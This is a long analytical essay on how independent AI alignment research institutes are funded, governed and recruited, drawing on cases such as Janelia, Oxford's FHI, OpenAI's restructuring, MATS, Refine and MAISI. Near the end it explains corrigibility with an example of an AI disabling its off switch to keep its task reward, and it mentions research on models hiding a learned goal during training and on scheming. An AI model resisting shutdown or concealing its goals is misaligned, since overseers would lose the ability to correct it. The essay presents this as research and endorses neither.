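In June 2000 Roche decided to close the Basel Institute for Immunology. The company wanted to spend more on genomics, so it moved the money to a new centre for applied research, as Drug Discovery Online's *Roche Shuts Down Basel Institute for Immunology* (2000) reports. Forty scientists lost their jobs. In a letter, Melchers named the local university, the federal technical university and the Swiss national research fund among the institutions that had not stepped in.

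The institute had as much freedom to choose its problems as almost any in the world, but it had no financial independence. Its success did not protect it, because Roche had changed its mind about what to fund, not about the quality of the work. A generous patron may even have made the closure harder to prevent, since an institute that has never needed other funders has little reason to cultivate them.

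The institute's influence survived its closure. Melchers had supported more than 300 scientists as director, according to his Academia Europaea biography, and many went on to senior posts elsewhere. The Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies also remained influential through its alumni after it closed. But immunologists had universities and drug companies to go to. An alignment agenda with only three people and one funder could end when the grant does.

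### Four ways to pay for an institute

Roche's support lasted about 30 years, longer than most grants, so duration alone doesn't explain what went wrong. It also matters who can end the support, and how suddenly.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | No outsider, though markets can shrink it | Ties up a very large sum at the start |
| Long fixed grant | The funder, when the term ends | Dependence returns as the end approaches |
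| Several funders | Each funder, but only its own share | More applications, and possibly shared advisers |
| Government | Ministers or legislators | Eligibility rules and changes of policy |

An endowment gives the most protection. If an institute can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, the endowment must be 25 times its annual budget. Replacing Roche's $24 million a year would have taken $600 million. An endowment also protects an institute that has stopped doing anything useful, since no funder can close it.

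A long fixed grant leaves an institute more independent. A new immunology institute in Basel will receive more than $1 billion over 15 years from Fondation Botnar, according to Basel Area Business & Innovation's *New BIIE research institute established in Basel*. That averages about $67 million a year. The institute still has only one funder, but its researchers can plan a ten-year project.

Having several funders makes an institute less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. An institute with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. With four equal funders who decide independently, the chance that all four leave falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one leaves rises to 34%. If all four hold shares in the same AI companies, their decisions are not independent, and 0.01% is much too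 low.

An unusual project's chance of funding also depends on how funders combine their views. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of liking the project, independently. If a majority must agree, the project has about a 6% chance of getting money. If one enthusiast is enough, the chance is 67%. Lightcone Commons uses the one-enthusiast rule. Funders who want the same project split the cost, anyone can give more, and nobody has a veto. Habryka, who built both this platform and the process behind SFF's rounds, describes SFF as "risk averse" in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Requiring only one enthusiast will also let through more bad projects, for the same reason that separate research groups keep more bad methods alive.

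New donors may prefer to let someone else choose what they fund. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, predicts that by default many will give to safe, easily understood projects or to cautious regranting organisations, which give out other people's money and tend to make correlated mistakes. Mowshowitz is a paid evaluator on the platform that is supposed to prevent this problem, so he has an interest in the warning.

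Government money would reduce dependence on fortunes made in AI, but it isn't always open to independent institutes. AI Forge, a programme of two American science agencies, funds work on interpretability and control, but only US universities can apply. Its awards are about $1.5 million for one year. Public money can also be mixed with company money. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Berger argues that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, though his grantees compete with them for the same people.

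The best arrangement depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives. At a 4% spending rate, a $500 million endowment can fund one institute at $20 million a year indefinitely. The same money could pay for eight such institutes for three years. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. On that view, an endowment leaves most of the money unspent when it matters most. But if the most neglected ideas need ten years of work, institutes with three-year grants may all avoid them.

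## Which forms of governance keep an institute different?

An institute with secure funding can still become ordinary, because its staff bring habits from their old employers and worry about their next ones. Rules about who makes decisions, and for how long, can slow this. But some of these rules can also give a founder so much control that the institute becomes a small monoculture itself.

### Why new institutes come to resemble old ones

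In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field look so alike. Their article *The iron cage revisited* describes a paradox: people who try sensibly to change their organisations end up making them more similar. DiMaggio and Powell identify three pressures:

- **Coercion** comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. A university, funder or government can insist that an institute follow its rules.
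- **Imitation** is a common response to uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems successful.
- **Professional norms** come from shared training. People from one profession take the same idea of good work to every employer.

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike when they depend on a few sources of money and when their goals and methods are unclear. Both conditions hold in alignment research, where one grantmaker supplies most of the philanthropic money and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

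Arbesman (2026), in *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?*, sees the same pattern in new research organisations. Scientists who join an unusual institute know that it might fail or not suit them, and that their next job will probably be at a university, so they keep publishing in the journals that universities respect. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, two writers on how science works, call this the "shadow of the future". If enough staff behave this way, the institute comes to resemble a university department without anyone planning it.

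Investors can push an institute to become more like an ordinary company. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, created Interval Research in the 1990s for open-ended work. Within a few years he asked for "less R and more D", and the laboratory had closed by 2000. Tax law also makes founders choose between a nonprofit and a company, which affects whom they can ask for money.

Arbesman suggests that donors should find interesting teams, commit the money and then leave them alone, though he supports this with examples rather than data. Conventional institutions can also produce unconventional ideas. For example, the law professors whom the Olin Foundation supported spread an unconventional approach while holding conventional university posts. These pressures matter for diversity only if they change what people study.

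### Janelia: ending research areas on schedule

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists at universities and also runs its own laboratory, the Janelia Research Campus, which opened in 2006. According to Janelia's history of its founding, the planners studied Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, then copied what the two had in common, such as small groups whose leaders still did experiments. Copying other institutes can thus make a new one more unusual if its founders choose unusual models.

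HHMI decided how people would work at Janelia before it chose what they would study. It paid for all the research, refused government grants and gave nobody tenure. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* describes five-year renewable appointments for 24 group leaders. Gerald Rubin, the first director, hoped to attract people who would rather have a million dollars a year for research than a salary for life.

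This worked as a way to recruit. Rubin and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, report in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019) that many recruits gave up tenure elsewhere. But Rubin and O'Shea also noticed "a slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" whenever managers did not resist it. People increasingly tried to maintain successful programmes and document their own achievements, at the expense of risky and collaborative work. Secure funding and distance from universities were not enough to prevent this. Nearly all of Janelia's scientists would eventually need jobs elsewhere, where employers would judge them partly by their position in author lists.

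In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea announced a more radical design. Each research area would last 15 years. Janelia would expand from two areas to three and replace one every five years, so one would always be new. An open competition would choose most of the new areas. Rubin and O'Shea wanted a fixed end date because they thought nobody could tell at the time when an area had stopped benefiting from Janelia's support. They reasoned that other funders would probably continue work that had succeeded, and that Janelia should perhaps concede defeat on work that had not.

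They also set terms for the scientists:

| Position | Length of appointment | Support for those who leave without further HHMI funding |
|---|---|---|
| New group leader | Five years, then five more after a successful review | Two years of funding, about $1.5 million |
| Senior group leader | Seven years, renewable once | About three times the group's annual budget |

Successful scientists can instead compete to take HHMI funding to another institution. This lets Janelia close a research area without implying that the people in it have failed. It also means that concern about future jobs has less influence on scientists' current work, since universities can more easily hire someone who brings funding.

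The timing of Janelia's review looks sensible, because HHMI's university investigators pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years. A much earlier review would miss most of the benefit. The 15-year limit has less support, because Rubin and O'Shea based it on 12 years' experience with two research areas. Janelia has since made the plan more flexible. A Janelia leaflet describes one to three areas at a time, with a budget of $130 million a year and about 600 employees.

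It is hard to say how much Janelia has added to biology. When HHMI decided to build it, the alternative was to expand from 300 university investigators to 360. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia did work nobody else would have done in the same period, particularly in building tools such as the new fluorescent dyes it has sent to more than 900 laboratories. But they were judging their own institution, and they admit that its impact will remain difficult to compare with that of ordinary academic laboratories.

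### The Future of Humanity Institute: freedom inside a university

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. Its researchers studied threats to humanity's survival before the field was an established academic subject. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

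Bostrom tried to shield his staff from ordinary academic duties, and FHI tolerated eccentrics and held few planning meetings. But when money was short in the early years, staff sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. The institute was also part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Faculty members on appointment panels had to be able to understand candidates' work, and it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose main discipline was not philosophy.

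More money did not solve this problem. In 2018 Coefficient Giving granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze them. According to Sandberg, it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

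The faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money in 2020. The institute had grown to about 40 people, but many of its researchers then left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

Oxford's statement on closing FHI, which Ough (2024) quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, explains very little. The university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It recognised FHI's contribution and expected other Oxford researchers to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

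Ough's interviews suggest that both sides contributed to the conflict. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Another former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his 2021 resignation letter but said Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew.

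FHI also depended too heavily on its director, Bostrom. In 2023 the university suspended him while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It eventually concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. He could not contact his colleagues during the suspension, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

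Two related organisations did better. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The Global Priorities Institute stayed in the same faculty and was still open when Ough wrote in late 2024, but its work looked more like conventional academic research. FHI's senior staff considered leaving the university, moving to the physics department, or appointing a chief executive while Bostrom continued to direct research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford, whose prestige had helped an unusual institute be taken seriously.

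### OpenAI: the cost of competing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit alternative to companies that might put their own interests first. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called for "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all". Its legal form then changed in several steps.

| Date | Decision | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Start a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges | Researchers could focus on public benefit without having to earn a return |
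| 2019 | Create a company with capped profits under the nonprofit's control | Computing and staff would cost billions of dollars |
| December 2024 | Propose that the company run itself, with the nonprofit as a shareholder and charity | Investors wanted ordinary shares |
| May 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control but remove the profit cap | Talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general; more competition in AI |
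| October 2025 | Turn the company into a public benefit corporation | It could raise capital and attract staff more easily |

The cost of computing drove most of these changes. OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. In 2019 it estimated that building human-level AI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times as much.

At first, OpenAI designed an unusual structure to reconcile its mission with its need for capital, because "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to agree that the mission came first. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

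OpenAI's work changed despite these rules. In 2019 it planned to develop new technology instead of commercial products. By 2020 it needed to show investors that it could earn money, so it built a product.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the company could not function without its staff. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* points out that AI start-ups rely unusually heavily on scarce employees and on the resources of large technology companies. Safeguards that restrain only ordinary shareholders may therefore fail to restrain the people with the most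 power to change a company's mission.

The 2024 proposal would have reduced the nonprofit's role much further, limiting it to work in areas such as health care, education and science while the company controlled its own operations. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Coercion usually makes organisations more alike, but here it helped preserve the nonprofit's unusual control over the company.

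Imitation also played a part. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must consider a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. Altman wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that this form had become standard at other AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and made sense for OpenAI too.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the people who could overrule the company's directors were mostly those same directors. A second Foundation director was due to leave the company's board within a year.

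This arrangement may outlast the Foundation's stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes a special share that lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its 26%. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers to become a publicly traded company (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), which could bring in many more shareholders who expect a return.

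OpenAI argues in its defence that it could not have stayed at the frontier on donations, and the figures support this. Other institutes that want to train the largest models will also find it hard to avoid investors and their terms, but those that work on proofs can manage with far less money. In either case, a mission statement gives little protection. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) shows that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promise to benefit humanity, despite very different corporate structures.

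### What strong founders protect, and what they exclude

A strong founder can be the only reason an unusual institute exists. A committee of Oxford philosophers would probably not have created FHI, and Janelia's planners had to settle on a way of working before scientists arrived with their own expectations. Rubin and O'Shea found it was rarely possible to change how people preferred to work after they joined, so they recommend hiring only those who actively want the institute's culture. Hiring this way protects the culture but can also screen out people who would have questioned it.

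Short contracts can strengthen this effect. FHI gave people two- or three-year contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss permanent staff, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% received an extension. This allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates. But suppose half of an institute's recruits share the director's main assumptions, and the director renews 40% of them but only 20% of the others. The overall renewal rate is 30%, as at FHI, yet two thirds of those who remain share the assumptions. After another round at the same rates, 80% of those left do. A director could cause this without meaning to, since people who share our assumptions often seem more insightful.

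There is no good evidence that this happened at FHI. Its staff worked on subjects from pandemics to population ethics, and teams gained wide autonomy after its funding grew. But its early members were a fairly close group. Sandberg, one of the first recruits, already belonged to the same online transhumanist community as Bostrom and lodged in the same house.

Tenure would protect dissenters from a director's taste, but it would also make it harder to close a programme that had failed. Janelia's exit funding is a useful compromise because a researcher who expects two years of support after leaving can disagree with the director more safely, while the institute can still change direction. Dividing an institute into parts with their own leaders, as in the federated structure of the new alignment institute Resolution, could also stop one person from deciding every renewal.

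The power to close programmes quickly has similar risks. In Issues in Science and Technology, the heads of Salk and Carnegie praise independent institutes for being able to start and end research programmes quickly. That helps when a director recognises a mistake, but it can also let a new director close an unpopular group because they dislike its approach. An end date set in advance gives the group time to produce results and makes it harder for a successful group to stay indefinitely.

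Outside scientists can correct a founder's blind spots, provided they don't control everything. The Perimeter Institute took advice from a leading string theorist and still hired people who worked on rival approaches. At the Future of Humanity Institute, outsiders on appointment panels could influence hiring, which pushed the institute towards conventional candidates. An alignment institute could ask its critics to review its research without letting them veto its appointments.

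A host university that appoints the director can choose someone who will bring the institute back into line, but if the founder can never be replaced, the institute is stuck with that person's weaknesses. A board independent of both could keep a founder in charge of research while someone else managed the organisation, much as FHI's staff proposed. The case for such a board is stronger at a larger institute, because an informal group of four can cope with a director who dislikes administration more easily than a staff of 40 can.

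## Does hiring bring in new ideas or copy the old ones?

Rules that protect dissenters have little effect at an institute that has never hired any. In alignment, many job applicants come from a few training programmes, where established researchers select them, supervise their projects and later recommend them to employers. These programmes have helped the field grow quickly, but programmes designed to bring in unfamiliar ideas have achieved less, partly because researchers find it hard to do good work in a subject far from their own.

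### How a field trains its successors

A newcomer usually starts on a mentor's project. The mentor picks someone who can help with it, teaches them the methods, publishes with them and gives them a reference. Some newcomers then become mentors and repeat the process. Old ideas can stay dominant this way even if nobody opposes new ones, because twenty mentors can train about twenty times as many people in their agenda as one mentor can, and an agenda with no mentors has nobody to train newcomers.

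MATS, the largest alignment training programme, pairs fellows with mentors for ten to twelve weeks and funds most of those who apply for an extension of six to twelve months. It has trained more than 500 researchers. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

For autumn 2026, MATS offered seven tracks, including experiments on models, theory, policy and biosecurity. Its mentors came from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Fellows' freedom to choose projects depended on the mentor. One biosecurity mentor welcomed ideas they had not thought of. The mentors of a stream on scheming (when a model secretly works against its developers' wishes) planned to set the direction of every project. Anthropic's mentors pitched projects for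 fellows to choose from, though fellows could also pitch their own. According to MATS, fellows from the Anthropic stream often find long-term jobs at places like Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

MATS said in a retrospective on an earlier cohort that it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. Since fellows mostly work on their mentors' agendas, the choice of mentors probably affects the range of topics more than the choice of fellows does.

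Admissions can still filter out unusual people. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. A language model graded the applications. For the experimental track, *Are the composite weights right?*, another part of the analysis, gives the formula for the overall score:

$$C = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

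*R*, *T* and *S* are the scores for research, technical and soft skills. The multiplier *m* is 1 if an applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

If each score is out of ten, an outstanding researcher from a distant field who scores 9 for research skills gets the same credit as someone with direct experience who scores 5.4. To make up the difference, the outsider would need about five more points for technical skills.

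The analyst tried other multipliers and found almost no improvement, but judged them by how well the overall score predicted which applicants the mentors would rank. If mentors prefer people who already know their subject, a formula that marks down outsiders will predict the mentors' choices well. The test cannot show whether the outsiders would have had better ideas.

Applications are also weak predictors of how well people will do. Across three cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The ratings cover only people MATS admitted, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

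References from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference, and the analyst recommends pointing them out to the mentors who make the final choice. Someone who has spent ten years in linguistics is unlikely to have such a reference.

References matter again when fellows look for jobs. The same analysis reports a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, in which 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni, but their answers suggest that a mentor provides access to employers as well as training.

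There is some evidence that the programmes reach new people. Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that only 12% had done another such fellowship beforehand. The true share may be higher, because people may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. People new to fellowships may also have the same degree as everyone else and have read the same forums.

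Frontier labs now train newcomers too. More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, about two fifths as many as MATS has trained in total. They work on some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. The fellowship gives the field more researchers, but any who later join an independent institute will have learned the subject from Anthropic's list of problems.

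### What it costs to change subject

An institute could avoid the usual programmes and recruit established scientists from other fields. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The NIH sometimes offers grants for research on a topic it chooses. Myers measured how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier work, then estimated how that similarity and the money on offer affected whether they applied.

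Scientists were willing to change direction, but even a small change took a substantial amount of money. To illustrate how quickly the cost could rise, suppose a funder had to double a grant for each step between a scientist's earlier work and a new topic. Attracting that scientist to a topic three steps away would then take eight times the original grant.

Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. For an alignment institute, this suggests making generous offers to people whose work is fairly close to alignment, such as the complexity theorists whom the UK AI Security Institute planned to pay. People from more distant fields would probably cost more, but they might also be more likely to question the assumptions of alignment research.

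Alignment may differ from the NIH's topics because some scientists would switch to it out of concern about AI, whatever the pay. But someone who joins an institute may have to give up a secure job, whereas a biologist can accept a grant for a new topic and keep the same laboratory.

Persuading people to move is only part of the problem, because their work may suffer. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research*. They measured how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that each cites:

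$$\Phi = 1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *u* lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and *v* does the same for the earlier work. The pivot is 0 if the two mixes of journals are identical and 1 if they have no journals in common. If a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

The further researchers pivoted from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Roughly 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were in the top 5% of their field by citations, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. This pattern appeared in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown stronger over the past five decades.

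The penalty for changing subject remained when Hill and colleagues looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the retraction of another team's paper and the COVID-19 pandemic. This makes it less likely that the penalty arises only because people change subject when their work is already going badly. It also appeared whether or not researchers worked with others, so giving an outsider an experienced collaborator may help without solving the problem.

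An institute that recruits from distant fields should therefore expect many of the recruits' papers to have little influence. It might still value the successful few more highly if they open up approaches that nobody else would have tried. Citations can't show whether they do, because they are biased towards popular subjects.

### Refine and PIBBSS

In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator in London for people who wanted to develop their own alignment agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* lists beliefs that put newcomers off, such as the idea that they must master mathematics and philosophy or have a machine learning background. It also points out that people who start alone rarely know anyone who can give them feedback on their work. Refine paid participants and gave them that feedback.

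Adam Shimi, who organised Refine, wanted "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds" who would produce agendas radically different from existing ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives the results for the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas that were not radically different from established approaches, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last felt unready to work directly on alignment. Shimi scored this as zero out of five.

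Part of the explanation was that Refine advertised on websites and in chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear reasoning and AI risk. The applicants were similar in many ways, and some participants already worked in alignment. Shimi thought Refine could never have found a linguist or a sociologist without approaching such people directly. Shimi also regretted not selecting more strongly for people who could tolerate working independently, and not teaching participants enough about the alignment problem at the start.

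By other standards, Refine did fairly well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Several established researchers thought participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though others were critical.

Zero out of five is also weak evidence about programmes of this kind. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Three months was also very short, since even Howard Hughes investigators needed years to pull ahead of their peers.

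Shimi decided not to run another cohort of Refine, partly because MATS and other programmes were growing. But a commenter pointed out that MATS did not emphasise new agendas. A participant in the MATS pilot recalled it as more open-ended than later rounds. Shimi agreed that Refine's main remaining value would have been in reaching very different people, and hoped that PIBBSS might reach them instead.

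Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. Such training leaves the hardest questions to the next generation, which makes less sense if time is short. Shimi preferred to work on those questions directly at Conjecture. This is a reasonable choice for someone with a plan, but it does not help a field whose existing plans may share a mistake.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) started its fellowship in the same year. It looked for researchers who studied intelligence outside AI, in subjects such as neuroscience, evolution and economics, and paired them with people in alignment. Clay notes that it aims at people at doctoral level, who bring more expertise than most beginners.

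According to Conjecture, PIBBSS brought together a more varied group than Refine but struggled with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. The pivot penalty would lead us to expect this. A physicist can apply familiar mathematics to a neural network, while a sociologist may have to explain why sociology is relevant before anyone can judge the work.

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, were both PIBBSS affiliates and founded the research organisation Simplex. They brought a theory from physics into alignment research, about how an ideal observer predicts a partly hidden process. With colleagues, they trained small language models on sequences from such a process and found that the models' internal activity contained a map of the observer's changing beliefs. The theory was new to most alignment researchers, but the result belongs to interpretability,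 already one of the field's largest topics. It is also unclear how much PIBBSS contributed, since both researchers might have entered the field without it.

### Should colleagues share the same values?

Many organisations concerned with AI risk prefer to hire people who share their values and worldview. The practical case for this is strong, because colleagues who agree on the goal don't have to keep debating it and can make decisions without asking a manager each time. Suppose a research director has 20 hours a week for supervision. If people who share the director's priorities need two hours each and others need five, the director can supervise ten people who share those priorities but only four who don't.

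Some alignment research could help people misuse AI, so an institute may also want staff it can trust to keep that work secret. A researcher who cares about the danger is also less likely to drop a difficult problem for one that is easier to publish, or to leave for a better-paid job making AI more capable. Clay roughly estimated that only 4.5% of fellowship alumni worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. But the fellowships may have chosen people for their commitment, so the figure does not show what other recruits would do.

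The drawback is that people who agree on values often agree on much else, and nobody argues about an assumption that everyone holds. Lively debate over smaller questions can make the group seem more open than it is. Someone who questions a basic belief may appear not to have understood it, and people who feel they don't fit in will leave or never apply. As with selective contract renewals, the problem can grow even if each choice looks sensible.

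Much of this dispute depends on whether an institute can select people for their goals without also selecting them for their theories. A person may badly want AI to be safe and still reject the usual account of how it could go wrong. But interviewers can't observe values directly, so they tend to rely on signs such as which forums an applicant reads, whom the applicant knows and whether the vocabulary sounds familiar. These signs also indicate shared assumptions. An applicant's past sacrifices or persistence with a hard problem would be better evidence of commitment, though harder to check.

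Institutes can reduce the need for supervision by hiring for experience as well as for shared values. Resolution, for example, prefers experienced staff, who need less supervision. An experienced outsider could therefore be easier to employ than a beginner, at least once they have learned enough about alignment to choose a useful problem.

### Recruiting a whole discipline

Refine and PIBBSS looked for promising individuals. Some newer efforts instead recruit many people from one discipline, because a lone linguist among programmers has no colleagues who can tell good linguistics from bad. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) include cryptographers, and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is for mathematicians.

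In July 2026, University of Toronto professor Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. In September he became scientific director of MAISI, an AI safety institute with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models.

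Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on questions without known answers. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI's first full semester will start in January 2027. It will hold seminars and form working groups like a mathematics department, but it has no parent institution. It will publish through blogs and lecture notes when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman says the institute isn't interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped".

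This design addresses some of Refine's problems. Faculty members already know how to do independent research, and they can judge each other's proofs. They can also keep using their own methods, which may make the move easier for them than for a sociologist. If they have university posts to return to, they can try an unfamiliar subject without risking their careers. The Canadian neural network programme also had this advantage.

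MAISI may still add more people than ideas. Its visitors will begin with existing theories, and Tsimerman says, "We're not reinventing the wheel". One of Tsimerman's main questions is how to work out what a neural network has learned by studying the numbers inside it, which interpretability researchers already study. Alignment research also already attracts mathematicians. MATS reports that strong candidates for its theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* describes an earlier six-week programme that ended in December 2025.

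People from one discipline can also share its blind spots. Thirty mathematicians may prefer problems they can state precisely, even if the greatest dangers come from how companies use AI or how people respond to it. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, including one on a geometry problem that Tsimerman had tried to solve. Mathematicians may therefore contribute most by working out how to define a safety guarantee, which is slower and less certain work than proving it. A semester leaves little time for that, so progress will depend heavily on how many visitors continue the work after they go home.

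## What have independent alignment institutes changed so far?

Independent institutes have supplied some of alignment research's central concepts and at least one agenda that the frontier labs adopted. They have had much less effect on how the labs train their models. When Resolution, the best funded of the new institutes, launched in June 2026, its founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

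| Organisation | Founded | Funders | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Private donors, later also Coefficient Giving | A mathematical theory of agents |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Coefficient Giving and others | Formal explanations of what models do |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Useful work from models that may be untrustworthy |
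| Timaeus | 2023 | Donors on Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund | A mathematical theory of how networks learn |
| LawZero | 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving | AI that predicts but pursues no goals |
| Resolution | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Several theoretical agendas in one organisation |
| Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) | 2026 | Include public donations | Precise definitions and proofs, as in cryptography |

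Coefficient Giving has funded at least five of the seven, so most of these organisations have separate leaders but a common patron.

### MIRI: questions that outlived the programme

MIRI changed the field's vocabulary more than its methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started it in 2000 with two supporters and without university backing, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Few academics then thought alignment worth studying, but the institute's essays and conferences drew in many people who later worked on it.

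In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague published a paper on *corrigibility*, the property of not resisting correction. Suppose an AI system scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. If it expects someone to press the off switch, it gains 10 by disabling the switch. Its designers could reward it for shutting down, but if they offer 12, it will press the switch itself. If they offer exactly 10, it scores the same either way, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. The paper did not fully solve this problem.

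The idea of corrigibility spread anyway. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that OpenAI puts more weight on corrigibility than Anthropic, which relies more on its model's own understanding of good and bad behaviour. Both companies try to instil these traits through training rather than equations like MIRI's.

Researchers also took ideas from independent institutes to AI companies. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and several colleagues described how a model might learn a goal of its own and hide it during training, a subject he had worked on at MIRI. He later joined Anthropic and led experiments on whether safety training removes hidden behaviour.

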